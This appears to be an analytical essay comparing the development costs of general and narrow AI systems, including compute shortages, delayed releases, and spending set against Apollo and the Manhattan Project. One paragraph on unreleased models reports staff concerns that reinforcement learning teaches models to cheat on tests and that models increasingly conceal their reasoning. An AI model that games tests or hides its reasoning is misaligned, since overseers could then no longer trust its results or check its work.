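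Google and Yale University took a similar route in biology in October 2025. Their model, C2S-Scale, started from Gemma, a general model that Google lets anyone download. The researchers turned each cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes in order of activity, so the model could learn from cells as it had from text. They then used it to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, to find one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system when a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug and a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, together raised a marker of this visibility by about 50%.

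That is one result in cells, not patients, and nobody compared the cost with that of a model trained only on cell data. Still, it suggests that a general model's usefulness to a specialist depends partly on whether the field's data can be written as text, as gene names can. The weather data that GraphCast uses can't be, at least not cheaply.

### Waymo's slow road

Driving is a single job, yet Waymo's driverless taxis took far longer to reach the public than any chatbot. Google started the project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger on public streets with nobody at the wheel. The project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet, in 2016. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024.

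Google spent about $1.1 billion up to 2015 on the self-driving car project that became Waymo. Waymo then raised about $11 billion from Alphabet and outside investors between 2020 and 2024, and another $16 billion in early 2026, when it was giving about 400,000 rides a week. If the first $12 billion had all been spent by then, it would come to about $58 a ride over ten years of rides at that rate. Some of the money bought cars and ran the service, so the development cost is smaller than this, but it is still very large for one task.

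Safety probably held Waymo back more than money did in its first decade. It had a rich parent company and cars that could handle ordinary traffic, but it had to make them safe in rare situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, and persuade regulators that it had done so. Unlike a chatbot user, who can ignore a bad answer, a passenger can't avoid the effects of a bad turn at speed. Waymo also maps each new city and tests its cars there before opening, and it needs depots, chargers and remote staff to advise stuck cars.

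A narrow system is therefore cheap to build only if its mistakes do little harm or its task rarely involves new situations. Starting from a general model has not yet been an easy solution. In 2024 Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on top of Google's general model Gemini. It planned a car's path well in tests, but it could handle only a few camera images at a time, did not use the cars' laser sensors and needed a lot of compute.

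### The compute shortage of 2026

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). The company linked its results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months in advance, and demand had grown much faster than anybody would have planned for. Anthropic (2026) put its annualized revenue at over $30 billion in April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and acknowledged that the growth had made its service less reliable at busy hours.

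Fortune (2026) reported a series of outages and stricter limits at peak times, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that some business clients left for competitors because of the downtime. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts at least three occasions on which Anthropic tried to free up compute and accidentally made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse, once for more than a month.

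Buying more chips in advance would have been risky. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too many. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

Fortune (2026) reported that in May Anthropic agreed to rent a SpaceX data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips, and in the same announcement ended the peak-hour reductions for its Pro and Max subscribers. This is good evidence that a lack of chips had caused the reductions.

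In a shortage, customers want more at the current price than the company can supply, which is almost the opposite of a product that costs too much to sell. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that companies would rather limit use than raise prices, so that everybody gets to try the product. If so, price lists for 2026 leave out part of the burden on customers, who also faced waits and interruptions.

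The leading laboratories, including those inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15%, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative because some companies disclose very little.

In the short run, a laboratory could get more chips by outbidding other users, and this seems to have happened. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks is most likely due to OpenAI and Anthropic. Laboratories can't keep doing this indefinitely. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, they have about 80% after five years. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data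 centres, which already costs nearly $1 trillion a year.

Scarce chips can also make a company release a more efficient model sooner, because it can serve more customers with the same chips. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 through lower prices and greater efficiency.

### Models held back for safety

Some delays in 2026 had little to do with chips, and that of Claude Mythos is the hardest to classify. According to the leaked draft that Nolan describes, the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, but far ahead of any other at hacking. Anthropic planned to start with organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April the company refused to release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards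 for the model's most dangerous abilities. The high running cost may have made waiting easier, but it would have been a reason to charge a high price, not to choose customers by what they do.

OpenAI's Astra is a clearer case of safety concerns delaying a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's own safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) adds that OpenAI would release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. The publicly visible delay lasted only a few weeks, but concern about running costs would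 not explain why OpenAI limited abilities according to their danger.

Developers may keep a model unreleased even if it is neither dangerous nor expensive. Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

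Safety concerns had broadened by late November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Many employees doubted that their strongest models were safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat on their tests, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. One of the unreleased models had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had been open for a century and a half, so customers would surely have paid for access.

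In their replies, the companies mostly described what they might do. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold models back even when this is costly. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

Business Today also describes the idea that a company could offer a very general model's abilities only through particular business, scientific or mathematical applications, instead of releasing them in full. Customers would then see a set of narrow products. These would not be evidence that generality had proved too expensive, because the developer would already have paid to build the general model behind them.

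### Are small specialists taking over?

Around a dozen people in the industry told Edwards in late 2025 that the future of AI is small agents with specialised jobs. Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer of the technology services firm Cognizant, argued that a model needs only enough ability to follow instructions in a limited field, use tools and communicate with other agents, and that any more is wasted. Another source asked whether a traveller who wants a room with a bathtub would rather use ChatGPT or an agent with a very deep database of hotels.

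Most of the products in the article are cheap adaptations of general models, and few are narrow systems. Hodjat said that Cognizant uses large language models, but not the biggest ones. The chip designer Arm builds custom extensions on top of a language model, and the hotel agent's advantage would be its data. Mozilla's Firefox browser does run small models on the user's own computer, but the reason its chief executive gave was that the data never leaves the device.

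Revenue suggests the opposite. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells general models almost exclusively, took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and that most of these can leave at short notice. Firms that could switch to a cheap specialist model but keep paying for a general one presumably think it is worth the money.

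They may soon change their minds. Quarterly growth slowed from 147% to 45%. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, two very large customers, have been pushing their staff to use in-house tools, and that many companies now limit what their engineers spend on AI. Much of the demand was also for a single use, programming.

Spending heavily on a general model doesn't guarantee customers either. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to pay for a leading model, and judged that three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, had not had the success they paid for. That is harsh on Google, but Meta's and xAI's spending illustrates that a high G is a risk as well as a cost.

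Revenue also undercounts cheap models, which bring in little money by design. At OpenAI's 2025 prices, GPT-4.1 nano had to handle fifteen times as much text as GPT-4.1 to earn the same amount. A small model that a firm downloads and runs itself adds nothing to any AI company's sales. Some of Anthropic's revenue probably came from developers of cheaper rivals. The company estimates that customers who broke its terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these probably include laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

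This comparison leaves out the largest narrow systems because their owners don't sell them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned AI chips equivalent to about 2.3 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, and cites outside estimates from the middle of that year that roughly half of Meta's AI compute went to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. If that split still held, these systems had the compute of about 1.1 million H100s, probably as much as Anthropic used for everything. They run so many times a day that even a tiny extra cost per use would add up to a large expense, and they help bring in nearly all of Meta's revenue, which was $164.5 billion in 2024.

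## Comparison with other large engineering projects

The data centres that hold these systems cost so much that people in the industry compare them with historical projects. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, told a conference in August 2026 that spending on AI had "dwarfed" the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, and that only the railways had cost more, according to the software vendor Lightsource (2026). He was referring to a whole industry's buildings and chips. Dennett had made a similar comparison about creating a single machine, as an argument against building humanlike agents. In a 2009 interview with Big Think, he said that making the robotic bird in his analogy, which would have to catch flies, "will dwarf the Manhattan Project".

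### Making the figures comparable

The Apollo program's cost in today's money depends on how it is adjusted for inflation. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion in the money of the time, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars by NASA's price index for space projects. Prices across the whole economy have risen less, and by that measure Apollo cost about $190 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* also calculates the spending that would take the same share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. This comes to $641 billion in 2019 dollars, compared with $264 billion by NASA's index. A price index is better for estimating what a project would cost to repeat, while a share of GDP shows how much of the country's effort it took.

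Official totals can also mix dollars from different decades. The Federal Highway Administration puts the cost of the US Interstate highway system at $128.9 billion, but that total adds spending from the 1950s through the 1990s without adjusting for inflation. Freeing Energy's *The US Interstate highway system cost $548 billion to build* converts each year's spending to 2020 dollars, and its total is about $670 billion in 2025 dollars. This roughly agrees with a count by GAO, the congressional audit office, which found over $370 billion of federal funding up to 2001, in that year's dollars, or about $640 billion today.

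Another common mistake is to compare a project's total cost with a single year's GDP. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP, but that is roughly its entire five-year cost divided by the GDP of 1945. His figure of 2.0% for the Interstates in 1964 implies spending of nearly $14 billion that year, when officials expected the whole system to cost about $47 billion, so he probably counted all American road building.

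The cost of designing something also differs from the cost of making each unit. According to Space Odyssey Hub, the most common error in writing about space budgets is confusing a programme's cost with the cost of a single flight. For AI, the design is the trained model, and the chips needed to run it are more like a factory. A laboratory's computing bill already includes rent that repays whoever built the data centre, so adding the cost of building the data centre to that bill counts the same money twice.

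The comparisons below use 2025 dollars, converted with the price index for the whole economy, except where the text says otherwise.

### One training run beside a chip, a drug, a film and a game

Most Claude models of 2026 needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost at most $98 million to $190 million at the rates worked out earlier.

| Project | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP | Final training run | $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion |
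| Grok 4 | Final training run | $0.5 billion |
| Advanced chip (2-nanometre) | Design, checking and software | $0.8 billion |
| New drug (median) | Its own development | $0.4 billion |
| New drug (median) | Its own development and a share of failures | $1.2 billion |
| *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* | Production, after British tax refunds | $0.6 billion |
| *The Last of Us Part II* (video game) | Development | $0.3 billion |

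The drug figures come from a 2020 study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, which covered 63 medicines approved in the United States between 2009 and 2018. The film's cost comes from company accounts filed in Britain, and the game's from a court document that Sony had poorly redacted. The chip figure, an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies, is the weakest, and is probably too high for a company that can reuse circuits from its previous chip.

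A final training run therefore costs about as much as a blockbuster film or game. Like the smaller drug figure, this excludes failures. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $10 on research compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. At that ratio, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would account for $1 billion to $2 billion, which is close to the cost of developing a drug when failures are included, or somewhat more.

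Narrow products such as drugs can also be very expensive to develop. A medicine usually treats only one disease or a few, but developing it costs more than training most general-purpose models. The chips used for training can cost far more to develop than the models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company had spent about $10 billion developing its Blackwell generation, enough for more than fifty training runs at $190 million each.

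### One laboratory's year beside an airliner and a physics instrument

OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. An airliner or a particle collider takes many years to build, so it is fairer to compare this figure with the project's average yearly cost.

| Project | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and development | $19 billion | 1 (2025) | $19 billion |
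| Merck (drug company), research and development | $18 billion | 1 (2024) | $18 billion |
| Boeing 787 airliner | $45 billion | 7.5 | $6 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider, without its detectors | about $6 billion | about 10 | $0.6 billion |
| James Webb Space Telescope | about $10 billion | more than 20 | under $0.5 billion |

The 787's total is a *Seattle Times* estimate from 2011, when Boeing delivered the first aircraft, and it includes early production as well as design. CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, puts its cost at roughly 5 billion Swiss francs. The dollar figure is approximate because exchange rates changed a lot during construction.

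OpenAI spent about three times as much per year as Boeing did on the 787, and around thirty times as much per year as the collider cost. But OpenAI works on many models in a year, most of which it never releases, just as Merck works on many drugs. The similarity between the two companies suggests that $19 billion is a normal budget for a very large company whose products depend on research, though Merck took more than a century to reach that size.

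The projects also differ in how many buyers or users their cost can be spread over. Boeing has delivered more than 1,100 of its 787s, so the programme's cost comes to about $40 million an aircraft. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 came to about $21 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. A physics instrument is built only once and has no such customers.

### The industry's data centres beside the bomb, the moon and the motorways

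Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. The Manhattan Project cost about $32 billion. The cost per gigawatt depends heavily on which equipment's power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, because cooling and other equipment also use electricity. The most expensive site in that database, Microsoft's Fairwater, will cost over $100 billion when complete.

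Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than double the $105.8 billion of a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) gives $556.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The next table compares this spending with public projects, using the peak-year shares for Apollo and the Manhattan Project from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

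| Project | Total | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $32 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, 1960–1973 | $190 billion to $309 billion | 0.4% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1991 | $670 billion | about 0.4% |
| Five technology companies, January to September 2026 | $557 billion | about 2.3% |

The Interstate share assumes spending of $3.3 billion in 1967, when Congress had authorised about $3 billion and the states added roughly a tenth. The 2.3% figure assumes that the companies keep spending at the same rate all year and that US GDP is $32 trillion.

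That last share is too high as a measure of AI, because the companies also build for other purposes and in other countries. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business; the rest of the company includes warehouses and delivery. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, warns of an error in the other direction, because companies increasingly lease data centres that don't appear in these totals.

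Estimates for the first quarter of 2026 depend on what is counted. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, puts the capital spending of the same five companies at about 2% of US GDP. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, includes only AI-related investment within the United States and gets about 0.8%. To separate AI from ordinary office computers, she extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and counted only spending above it. Even the lower figure is twice the share of GDP that Apollo or the Manhattan Project reached at its peak. The five companies' quarterly spending has since risen by about half, so AI-related investment has probably passed 1% of GDP.

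Sekhon's claim about the railways is harder to check. The United States has no official national accounts for the nineteenth century, and Tunguz's figure of 6.0% of GDP at the railways' peak is a reconstruction. But house building is another larger case. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts it at 6.6% of American GDP in 2005.

The technology companies' total spending has quickly caught up with that of the public projects. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, a total of $1.19 trillion. That is $875 billion more than the companies would have spent at their 2022 rate of $159 billion a year. The increase is about equal to the combined cost of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Interstates at general prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion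 for 2027 alone.

### Public and private money

The American government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the moon landing, so neither had to earn revenue. The Manhattan Project cost fifteen times its first estimate of $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" without knowing what the money was for. Apollo's funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA stopped requesting money for the program once it had met the goal.

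Data centres have to pay for themselves, and investors can lose patience before they do. Epoch AI calculated from company filings that the five companies' capital spending was growing 70% a year and their cash from operations 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Spending did overtake cash, and over the first nine months the companies spent $14 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Murugaboopathy. Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion in the third quarter. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut within six months, PYMNTS reports.

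The telecoms boom shows how such spending can end. Slok estimates that telecoms spending was 1.2% of GDP in 2000, just before its collapse helped cause a mild recession. But private builders don't depend on a single legislature, and if one company stops, the others can carry on.

### Shared buildings and short-lived chips

Total spending on data centres is a poor guide to the cost of any one model, because many models and customers share the same chips. About half of Google's computing for machine learning, for example, goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and some of the rest runs recommendation systems like Meta's.

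A single site can also train many models. xAI plans to expand its Colossus 2 data centre to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP run worked out earlier needs 93.6 million chip-hours, which that many chips would supply in under three days if they ran equally efficiently. The site could do about 130 such runs a year, so charging its whole cost to one model would overstate the cost of that model.

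The other difference is how long the assets last. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote of AI data centres that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". According to Fitzgerald, Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went to data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. A company that owned $1 trillion of assets in those proportions, with buildings that lasted 25 years on average, would have to spend about $108 billion a year to replace the equipment and $14 billion to replace the buildings. Replacing a $1 trillion road network that lasted 40 years would take $25 billion a year.

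The yearly cost of the one-gigawatt data centre also depends on how long its computing equipment lasts. Epoch AI's main estimate is about $8.5 billion, including financing. This rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Operating costs, including electricity, make up only about a tenth of the main estimate.

Companies usually replace chips because better ones exist, often before the old ones fail. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.5-fold a year, the same money would buy about eleven times as much computing power after six years, whereas a rebuilt road carries roughly the same traffic as before. The short life of chips makes the total cost harder to compare with a railway's, but the money spent replacing them can also add computing power.

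### Where Dennett's comparison holds

Dennett's comparison is far off for a single model. A $190 million training run costs about 0.6% as much as the Manhattan Project did, or about 6% with research added at OpenAI's ratio. One laboratory's spending comes much closer, since OpenAI spent $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025 combined. That is more than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's cost, though only a seventh of Apollo's when adjusted for general inflation.

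Only the AI industry as a whole has dwarfed the Manhattan Project in spending. Its five biggest data-centre builders spent seventeen times the project's cost in nine months. But Dennett expected the expense to come from designing a vast number of intricate parts for one machine, whereas data centres are expensive because companies buy the same racks of chips over and over, largely to serve more customers and run more experiments.

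In the same interview, he said engineers could take a cheaper route and make "quasi birds", which do part of what a bird does without copying it perfectly. Two years later the American company AeroVironment showed a 19-gram robotic hummingbird that could hover and fly indoors but couldn't catch flies. The US defence research agency DARPA had provided about $4 million for it. General-purpose models are similar, since they can hold a conversation without having a body or a childhood.

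Dennett's other point, that nobody would pay, is true of some large machines. In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. By then its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. The higher estimate is about $23 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly what OpenAI would spend on research and development in fourteen months at its 2025 rate. The collider depended almost entirely on Congress for money, whereas OpenAI could draw on many investors and some 50 million paying subscribers.
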